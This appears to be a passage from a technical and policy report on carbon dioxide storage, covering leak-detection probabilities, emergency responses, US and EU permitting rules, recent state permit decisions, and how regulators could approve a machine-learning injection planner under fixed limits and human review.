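The gas behaves the same way in both columns, so a probability of containment is hard to interpret unless the boundary and the standard are given with it. The simulated wells were also leakier than other studies assume, so these results are pessimistic.

The network groups leaks into only five size classes, which distorts one of the main results. The top class starts at 10,000 tonnes, so the network counts a leak of 15,000 tonnes as a failure even though the standard allows 22,000. This stricter boundary lowers the starting probability of containment from 97.5% to 67%.

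If the less sensitive of the study's two seismic surveys then detects gas and nobody repairs the well, the 67% falls to 8%. A detection by the more sensitive survey is less alarming, because the leak could be small. If that survey detects nothing, the result is more reassuring than the same result from the other survey. A large escape from the wider boundary is less likely when gas is detected in a lower layer but not higher up.

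The network derives its chances of detection from fixed size limits, so it appears to leave out false alarms. A simpler calculation shows why they matter. Let *c* be the probability of containment before the survey, *d* the chance of detecting a failure and *f* the chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability of containment is

c × f / (c × f + (1 − c) × d)

If an instrument has *d* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a warning lowers *c* from 67% to 10%. If *f* is 20%, the warning lowers *c* only to 31%. At a site where *c* starts at 99%, a warning from the first instrument lowers it to about 85%, as in the earlier false-alarm example. If a survey with that instrument finds nothing, *c* rises from 67% to 95%.

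That reassurance does not cover leaking faults, because the simulations leave them out. Engineers should therefore question the model, as well as update the probabilities, when readings are unexpected. At Decatur, the initial modelling predicted that the gas would reach a monitoring well in 18 months, but it arrived in three.

### What to do after a warning

The first responses should be quick, cheap and easy to reverse, which suits a warning that is probably false:

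| Response | How soon it works | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Check the instrument | Hours to weeks | An unnecessary shutdown |
| Cut the injection rate | Within days nearby, months a few kilometres away | New fractures, fault slip and some flow up old wells |
| Stop injecting | Same delay, larger effect | Further growth in the amount of gas that could escape |
| Pump out brine | Weeks if the wells exist, years if not | Brine leaks and fault slip, including far from the injector |
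| Repair the leaking well | Weeks to months, or longer if access is difficult | Further leakage through that well |

Checking an instrument means comparing its readings with those of its neighbours, recalibrating it and taking a sample. This step needs a deadline because blaming a faulty gauge is reassuring and may be correct. The first sign of the larger Decatur leak was instrument trouble. If an instrument monitoring a well through the caprock fails and the operator can't restore it within, say, 30 days, the missing data should count as a warning.

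If the warning involves pressure near a safety limit, the operator should cut the injection rate before the check is finished. In rock like that in the earlier pressure example, the effect of the cut would take about a day to travel 500 metres and about three months to travel five kilometres. If brine has already started to rise up a distant well, the cut may therefore seem to do nothing for weeks.

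Stopping injection takes minutes, but it doesn't remove the gas already underground. A layer of carbon dioxide 50 metres thick would still exert about 0.2 megapascals of extra upward pressure. If a project that stores a million tonnes a year has nowhere else to send its gas, a one-week shutdown also releases about 19,000 tonnes into the air. That is roughly five to seven times the amount that leaked at Decatur, where the gas stayed deep underground. Even so, if the evidence points to a growing fracture or a failing well, a temporary shutdown that comes too early is better than risking permanent damage.

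Pumping out brine lowers the pressure faster than stopping injection alone. Askar and Illangasekare studied extraction wells in the storage zone as a way to reduce brine leaks far from the injection well. Extraction helps much less with gas that is already rising through buoyancy.

Repair is the only one of these responses that closes the path. The usual method is to make holes in the casing and squeeze cement through them, but Lackey and colleagues put its success rate at typically below 60%. If attempts were independent, a second would raise the chance of success to at most 84%, although whatever made the first fail may well make the second fail too. The network study assumes that repairs seal wells instantly and completely, so it overstates what detection can achieve. Lackey and colleagues estimate that a repair costs around $275,000 for an onshore well and $15 million for an offshore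 one, though they call these figures speculative. Repairing a very small leak could cause more emissions than the leak itself.

The operator should settle some of these choices before injection starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep the project running. They include which readings trigger a cut or a stop in injection, how soon an instrument must be checked, who can order a shutdown, and whether to drill brine wells early. Money for repairs also has to be available in advance. Louisiana Green Fuels' *Module C* (2025), part of a permit application, bases its emergency costs on fluid rising behind the casing of an injection well. That scenario is sensible, but the wells that leaked at Decatur were monitoring wells, so a plan should cover those too.

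Engineers should leave the repair method open until they know where the leak is and what caused it. A learned planner could safely be allowed to reduce the injection rate or stop injection, within limits on how often it does so. Restarting should require an engineer's approval, because a planner that has wrongly dismissed a warning could otherwise resume injecting into a leaking site.

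## What regulators require and how a learned planner can meet it

Operators share some of these decisions with regulators. In the United States, anyone who wants to store carbon dioxide permanently in deep rock needs a Class VI permit, named after a category of injection well that EPA created in 2010. The law behind the permit protects underground drinking water, so regulators mainly assess whether the project would endanger an aquifer that people could drink from. EPA issues the permits in most states, but a growing number of states now issue their own.

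### The steps of a Class VI permit

In the United States Energy Association's *Step-by-Step Path to a Class VI Permit* (2025), the company first meets with the regulator, then studies the rock, models where the gas and its pressure will go, and lists the old wells in that area. NETL's *Rules and Tools Crosswalk* (2022) summarizes the requirements, shown in the second column below. The federal rules do not mention machine learning, so the last two columns suggest where a learned model could fit and what a regulator could reasonably ask to see.

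| Step | What the operator must provide | Where a learned model could help | What the operator should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site description | Evidence of enough porous rock and a sound caprock | Finding faults in seismic images | How often it misses known faults |
| Area of review | A modelled map of where injection could endanger drinking water | Testing many versions of the rock | Its pressure error near the boundary |
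| Legacy wells | A list of wells in the area, with repairs where necessary | Finding lost wells on old maps | The share of known wells it finds |
| Monitoring plan | Tests that track the plume, the pressure and water quality | Placing instruments and sorting alarms | Leaks caught and false alarms per year |
| Financial guarantee | Money for repairs, plugging, aftercare and emergencies | Estimating the range of costs | The cost in bad cases |
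| Re-evaluation | A new area of review at least every five years | Faster history matching | Its earlier forecasts beside the measurements |
| Post-injection care | Monitoring for 50 years by default | Forecasting how the plume settles | Agreement with a full simulator |
| Closure | Evidence that drinking water is safe without more monitoring | Combining decades of data | Measurements that support the same conclusion |

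The rules also restrict how the operator runs the wells. Injection pressure normally has to stay below 90% of the pressure that would fracture the storage rock, and the wells need automatic shut-off devices. In Chen and Hosseini's simulation, Company A could go up to 98%, which would have broken the pressure limit.

Below those limits, an operator can usually vary the injection rate without seeking approval. A learned planner that only recommends rates could therefore work under an ordinary permit today. The operator would need approval to follow advice that changed one of the plans in the permit, for example by moving a monitoring well or ending a survey programme early.

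### Drawing the area of review

The area of review determines which old wells the operator has to look for, so a mistake in it can leave a leak path unrepaired. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 146.84 Area of review and corrective action*, requires "computational modeling" that considers faults, fractures and wells. The wording does not exclude a surrogate model, and it requires the model to run until the plume stops moving, until the pressure can no longer push fluid into drinking water, or until a date the regulator sets.

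Pressure usually sets the outer edge. A common method calculates how far the pressure must rise to push brine up an open well to the lowest drinking-water aquifer:

Δp = p_u + ρg(z − z_u) − p₀

Here *p_u* is the pressure at the base of the aquifer, at depth *z_u*; *p₀* is the pressure in the storage rock, at depth *z*, before injection; ρ is the density of the brine; and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the aquifer's base is at 500 metres, where the pressure is 4.9 megapascals, and the storage rock is at 2,000 metres, where the pressure before injection is 20.2 megapascals. If the brine's density is 1,050 kilograms per cubic metre, a rise of only 0.15 megapascals is enough.

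A surrogate that predicts total pressure to within 1% can still be off by 0.2 megapascals here, which is more than the threshold. Small errors also move the boundary a long way, because pressure falls slowly with distance. If pressure drops by 0.1 megapascals each time the distance doubles, a prediction that is 0.05 megapascals too low shrinks the radius by about 30% and the area by half. The operator would then have no reason to look for old wells in the half that was left out.

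Some applicants want to replace the open-well assumption with a more realistic model. Carbon TerraVault's *CTV VI Area of Review* (2025), part of an application in California, models how much brine would leak and how salty the aquifer would become. It accounts for dilution and for the mud left in old wells, which resists flow. Carbon TerraVault cites EPA guidance to support this approach, which is reasonable because few old wells are completely open. But the boundary then depends partly on mud that nobody has inspected for decades. A surrogate of this calculation should therefore include cases in which the mud has failed.

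Machine learning may be better suited to finding the wells than to drawing the boundary, because a person can check each detection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained a network to recognize well symbols on old topographic maps. It flagged 1,301 possible undocumented wells in four counties in California and Oklahoma. A false detection wastes a site visit, but finding no symbols on a map does not prove that there are no wells, since some were never mapped.

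### Setting the financial guarantee

The operator has to show that money is available to pay someone else for repairs, plugging and aftercare if it can't do them itself. The average cost is a poor basis for setting the amount. Suppose an area contains 50 old wells, each with a 2% chance of needing a repair. The average is one repair, but if the wells fail independently, there is a 26% chance of needing two or more, and money for three would be enough 98% of the time. If one contractor sealed them all with the same bad cement, many could fail together, and money for three repairs might be far too little.

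A learned model of well failures could help decide which wells to inspect first. It should not yet be used to reduce the guarantee, because the best models that Lackey and colleagues reviewed were right about only 60–80% of wells.

### Aftercare, closure and transfer to the state

After injection ends, the operator must keep monitoring the site for 50 years unless the regulator approves a different period. eCFR's *§ 146.93 Post-injection site care and site closure* lets an operator propose an alternative period during permitting, or ask to close the site early once monitoring supports it. If the evidence is still inadequate after 50 years, monitoring continues.

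The conditions for an alternative period come closest in these rules to a standard for surrogates. Analyses must be accurate and reproducible. Models must suit the site and match existing data, and the operator must use reasonably conservative values where site measurements are missing. The operator must also test how much the main uncertainties affect the result, which a surrogate makes much easier. The operator can keep the analysis reproducible by saving the trained network, its training data and the code. Ensuring that predictions are conservative is harder because a network can err in either direction, so the operator should add a margin based on the network's worst errors in tests.

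The European Union's 2009 directive on carbon storage sets conditions for a government to take over responsibility for a site. The operator must show that the gas behaves as modelled, that there is no detectable leakage and that the site is moving towards long-term stability. Normally, at least 20 years must pass after injection ends before the transfer. The operator must also seal the site, remove the injection equipment and pay a contribution that covers at least 30 years of expected monitoring.

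US federal law has no equivalent transfer, although some states offer one. North Dakota, for example, can take over a site ten years after injection ends. If leaks took 100 years on average to show, as in the earlier example, about half would have appeared after 20 years of injection and 50 years of care. The figure would be 33% after the EU's minimum period and 26% after North Dakota's. A clean record over any of these periods therefore can't establish that a site won't leak.

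The EU's comparison between actual and modelled behaviour has a weakness that learned models could make worse. If engineers refit the model every time new data arrive, the latest version will always agree with past data. The comparison is informative only if the operator has kept the original dated forecasts and the regulator compares those with what happened. An operator using a planner that retrains itself should archive each version's forecasts before the next measurements come in.

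### The SMART programme

The US Energy Department's SMART programme has built machine-learning tools for permit applicants and the officials who review their applications. *Virtual Learning to Support Class VI Permitting* (Hosseini, Pawar and Viswanathan, 2023) includes a Fourier neural operator and simpler neural networks among the planned forecasting methods. A user enters the injection rates, well positions, possible rock properties and the critical pressure. The software returns maps of pressure and gas over time, and draws the area of review.

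*Virtual Learning Environment for Geological Storage Applications* (Kutsienyo, Mudunuru and colleagues) describes a trial with data from the first storage project at Decatur. Users could change the injection rate or the permeability and see how the pressure and plume would respond. This could be very useful in a meeting, where a reviewer could ask what would happen if the rock were half as permeable and get an answer immediately.

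The programme's stronger claims need more support. The Gulf Coast Carbon Center's *Application of Machine Learning to Support CCS Deployment* (2024) tells groundwater regulators that SMART's models "surpass the existing standards" by accurately characterizing faults, fractures and rock layers. Neither this document nor the poster by Kutsienyo and colleagues gives an error figure. A network trained to imitate a flow simulator cannot be expected to predict flow better than that simulator, though one that analyses seismic data could well find faults that people miss. The Decatur trial concerned pressure and plume movement, so it does not show whether the tools would have predicted corroded tubing.

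If the applicant and the reviewer use the same surrogate, they will make the same errors, and their agreement will look like an independent check. Reviewers could use SMART to decide which questions to ask, then require the cases closest to a limit to be run in a different full simulator.

Regulators would also need some new skills. The Ground Water Protection Council's *Class VI Regulator Training Curriculum* (2024) teaches officials to assess site data, model inputs, flow modelling and monitoring results. For a surrogate, they would also have to ask which cases it was trained on and how it behaves outside them. The checklists in the *UIC Class VI Application Completeness Tool* (2026) would be an obvious place to add those questions.

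### What regulators have accepted so far

No regulator appears to have accepted a learned planner as evidence for a storage permit, and there is no clear public example of one accepting a neural-network surrogate as the main evidence for an area of review. Regulators have been more open to simpler approximations.

NETL's catalogue, which EPA staff helped to write, lists 59 computer tools that may be useful for permit applications. Sixteen are reservoir simulators. Another, NRAP-Open-IAM, estimates leakage risk by linking fast approximations of the reservoir, wells and aquifers. EPA's *Class VI (Geologic Sequestration) Permit Application and Permitting Tools* directs applicants to the catalogue, but the catalogue states that listing a tool is not an endorsement. An applicant can therefore propose a fast approximation but still has to persuade the reviewer that it works at that site.

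A study for USEA compares the stated limits of NRAP-Open-IAM and a related stress tool with the sites in current applications. The same comparison is a good first check for any surrogate. If a surrogate's training simulations stopped at a depth of two kilometres, a reviewer should not accept its forecast for a site at three kilometres.

The best precedent may be the safety assessment for WIPP, the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. It runs slow simulations for a limited number of cases and interpolates between them to cover thousands of possible histories of future drilling. Interpolation is a simple kind of surrogate, and the EPA has certified the repository several times on the basis of such assessments. But a reviewer can see exactly how an interpolation between two runs works, which is much harder with a neural network. Regulators could fairly require the applicant to rerun the network's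 worst and most borderline cases in the full simulator as a condition of accepting it.

### Repository certification and cleanup reviews

Unlike the Class VI rules, WIPP's rules include an explicit chance constraint. Over 10,000 years, the chance that releases exceed a set limit must be below one in ten, and the chance that they exceed ten times the limit must be below one in 1,000. The rules require a "reasonable expectation" of meeting this constraint, since nobody can prove what will happen over such a long period.

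The WIPP rules also determine how many sets of uncertain values the assessment must try. There must be a 95% chance that at least one set falls in the worst 1%. By the same arithmetic as for a record with no failures, that takes at least 299 random sets, and WIPP's analysts use 300. A storage regulator could write a similar requirement for a planner, and a surrogate would make that many runs practical.

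Approval at WIPP is also never final while the site operates. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* requires the Energy Department to submit new evidence every five years until decommissioning ends. EPA (2010) reviewed changes to the models and scenarios since earlier decisions and marked which modified models had been peer reviewed. The same approach would suit a learned planner, because a regulator could concentrate on what changed since the last approved version.

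Groundwater cleanup rules leave more room to change plans. At US Superfund sites where contamination remains above safe levels, the responsible agency reviews the remedy at least every five years. It can record a minor change in its files, but it must publish an explanation of a significant change and ask for public comment before a fundamental one. Hanford's managers have added wells within such a framework, so a tool like OPTIMA could be useful there without new law.

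Forecasts can also trigger legal duties. At disposal sites for uranium processing waste, eCFR's *§ 192.04 Corrective action* requires a cleanup programme when contamination is "found or projected" to exceed the limits. An owner might therefore have to act if a surrogate predicts such a breach, which gives the owner a reason to prefer an optimistic surrogate. A regulator should ask how far the surrogate both overestimates and underestimates contamination.

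Under the hazardous-waste rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*40 CFR Part 264*), an operator still cleaning up when the normal compliance period ends must continue until the water has met the standard for three consecutive years. This requirement sensibly guards against a misleadingly clean sample, but contaminant levels can take longer than three years to rebound, so a forecast of rebound should accompany the measurements.

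### Permitting moves to the states

EPA has been slow to issue storage permits. Hofmann (2026), in *Carbon Capture Is Booming*, counts 19 approved well permits and 142 applications under review, a third of which arrived within the past year. The law firm Hunton, in *Navigating Challenges to Class VI Permits Before the EPA Environmental Appeals Board*, counts 11 approved projects since 2010 and expects more legal challenges as approvals speed up.

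North Dakota, Wyoming, Louisiana, West Virginia and Texas already issue their own permits for injecting carbon dioxide underground. Colorado joined them in October 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Colorado now has the authority to greenlight injecting carbon dioxide underground*). Supporters expect states to decide faster and to know the local geology better. Critics worry that a state eager for investment will be a weaker check, and that residents will have less influence.

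The Texas oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission, gained permitting authority in November 2025. In an early test of that authority, it voted two to one on 15 September 2026 to approve three injection permits for ExxonMobil's Rose project near Beaumont. Enerdata's *ExxonMobil secures permits for 53 MtCO2 Rose CCS project in Texas (US)* (2026) lists the project at 53 million tonnes of CO2. The dissenter, Wayne Christian, wrote in a statement carried by The Gilmer Mirror's *Commissioner Christian Votes No on Carbon Capture Permit* (2026): "I remain unconvinced that the record adequately establishes the project's long-term safety." He was also concerned about groundwater and federal subsidies, according to World Oil's *RRC's Christian opposes ExxonMobil Rose CCS permit over safety, subsidy concerns* (2026).

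Industry presents storage as a way to clean up its emissions. *As Texas embraces carbon storage, a Black community questions the risks* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that Rose could be the first such project to operate in Texas, and that residents fear for their safety. In October, people gathered outside the city hall in nearby Nome to watch a safety demonstration that vented carbon dioxide into the air. Such a demonstration may help people prepare for a pipeline or wellhead accident, but it cannot answer Christian's question about the long term.

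Hofmann describes a plan to store gas beneath about 104,000 acres in southern Alabama. The county commission voted unanimously to oppose it, and a state committee delayed a bill that would have let residents vote on a ban. Laurie Lundy, who lives nearby, objects to the lack of community input. A more accurate planner would not resolve her objection, because the objection is about who gets to decide.

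The rules are still changing. The Texas Railroad Commission's *CO2 Notices* list proposed amendments to its storage rules, open for comment until 9 December 2026. State programmes must be at least as strict as the federal one, but they can differ in how they review models. A surrogate that satisfies officials in Texas may not satisfy those in Colorado, and a small state agency may rely more on the tool the applicant supplies.

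### Elk Hills

California, which has not taken over permitting, faces a similar question about who is in charge. In May 2026, California Resources Corporation began injecting carbon dioxide into Elk Hills, a century-old oil field in Kern County, under an EPA permit. *An Oil Field Became California's First Carbon Vault* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), by Alejandro Lazo of CalMatters, reports that the state had still not adopted its own storage rules 19 months after a legal deadline. State officials blame staffing problems and point to existing federal and county oversight.

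It is unclear which agency would take charge if gas escaped through one of the field's older wells. The state's oil and gas regulator oversees those wells, but CRC's emergency plan requires the company to notify EPA. A monitoring program that raised an alarm within minutes would be of limited help if the two agencies then spent weeks deciding which of them should lead the response.

Governor Gavin Newsom has praised the project, and California's air regulator says the state probably can't meet its climate target without far more carbon capture. Environmental groups are suing to stop the project. Their lawyer, Michelle Ghafar, argues that oil companies have a history of leaving others to clean up. The CalMatters opinion piece *Californians are paying for the oil industry's risky Plan B* (2026) objects to the public money involved. Both sides have a point, since the state may need carbon storage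 and still be unprepared for a failure.

The subsidies would be part of a learned planner's goal. CRC injects about 100,000 tonnes a year, which earns $8.5 million at the federal tax credit of $85 a tonne. Lazo calculates that filling the first reservoir within the credit's 12-year window would earn $3.2 billion. That implies injecting about 38 million tonnes over 12 years, at roughly 31 times the current rate. A planner set to maximize profit would therefore try to inject as fast as the permit and the gas supply allowed. It would assign no value to storage space left after year 12, so protecting the site would depend entirely on the permit's limits.

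CRC has also applied for California's fuel credits, whose rules require at least 100 years of monitoring after injection. This is twice the federal default, so the company's choice of subsidy may affect the length of monitoring more than any forecast does.

### Fixed plans or plans that adapt

People who favour fixed plans argue that residents can read and comment on them, inspectors can check whether the operator follows them, and courts can enforce them. If a program can rewrite the plan, the one in use may no longer be the one the public approved. The operator also has a financial reason to prefer changes that allow more injection.

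The case for adapting the plan is that the first version will probably be wrong. Snøhvit's operator had to move injection to another formation within about three years because the pressure rose too quickly. SMART's developers want operators to use live data for such decisions. Keeping to the original plan when pressure rises too quickly could be dangerous, and slow approval could delay a necessary change.

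Class VI rules require the operator to reassess the area of review at least every five years, or earlier if monitoring warrants it, and the regulator must approve any resulting change to the plan. The main disagreement is over what may change between reviews, which should depend mostly on the direction of the change. An operator should be free to inject less or measure more immediately, but should need approval to inject more, measure less or accept a higher risk.

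Small changes also need a limit on their total. A planner that raised the injection rate by 3% every three months would raise it by 81% in five years without making a large change at any step. Regulators should compare each setting with the approved plan as well as with the previous setting.

### A permit for a bounded decision rule

A regulator could let a planner adapt without giving up control by approving the rule that makes the decisions, together with limits the rule cannot change. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe software changes in advance, with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. Device makers usually learn much sooner than a storage operator whether a change has harmed anyone, so a storage permit would need tighter limits.

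It could work as follows:

1. The regulator sets limits on pressure at each injection well, known fault and legacy well, and on the extent of the plume. These limits sit outside the planner, so it cannot relax them as ConstrainedZero can relax its own threshold.
2. The operator submits a frozen version of the planner, with the results of the blind forecasts and stress tests described earlier.
3. Within the limits, the planner recommends injection rates and an engineer accepts or reduces them.
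4. If readings leave their predicted range, or an important instrument stays broken beyond its deadline, a simple preset rule takes over and cuts the rate.
5. Retraining creates a new version, which has to pass the same tests before use.
6. The approval expires after five years unless the regulator renews it.

The first and third parts fit into one line:

allowed rate = min(planner's rate, safe rate)

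The safe rate is the highest at which a cautious forecast of the pressure stays within every limit. Suppose an old well has the 0.15-megapascal limit from the earlier example. Injection so far could raise the pressure there by up to 0.05 megapascals, and each million tonnes a year of further injection could add as much as 0.08. The safe rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.08, or 1.25 million tonnes a year. If the planner recommends 1.5 million, the operator may inject only 1.25 million.

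The forecast has to cover both the next few months and the later peak in pressure at distant wells. It should also come from a model other than the planner's own, or one error could affect both numbers. Even then, the rule protects only the wells and faults on the list. The strongest reason to keep the expiry date is that five years of data may reveal something else that belongs on the list.

The operator should keep every recommendation, the data behind it, the version of the planner and the engineer's decision until the site closes. The current rule requires operators to keep the modelling data behind each re-evaluation for only ten years, so an operator could legally discard the records of a decision decades before that decision causes a leak in year 60.

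### Who is liable if the advice was wrong

Under a Class VI permit, the operator is responsible for stopping a leak and paying for the response, no matter who or what recommended the injection rate. This is a good default because the operator chose the planner, profited from its advice and could have rejected it. Regulatory approval would not normally shift the cost to the regulator, because US agencies have broad immunity for decisions that involve judgement.

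The operator could try to recover money from the software company, but a contract may cap the amount at a small fraction of the damage. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they mainly protect individuals who suffer injury or property damage. Claims generally expire ten years after the sale, and most of the failures that worry storage engineers could come much later.

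After a European government takes over a site, it can still recover its costs from the former operator if the operator was at fault, for example through negligence or deficient data. A learned planner makes fault harder to judge. An operator who followed an approved planner could argue that doing so was careful, and one who overrode it could be blamed if the site then leaked. The permit should settle part of this in advance by stating that injecting less than the planner recommends is never a breach. Otherwise, an engineer with good reason to doubt the planner might follow it anyway because that is easier to defend.

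The permit should also state that approval does not excuse an operator who ignores evidence that the planner is wrong. If gauge readings differ from its forecasts for a year and the operator keeps following it, responsibility for the damage should stay with the operator, even after a transfer to the state. The money to pay for that damage in 50 or 100 years has to be in a fund or insurance policy that will outlast both the operator and the software company.
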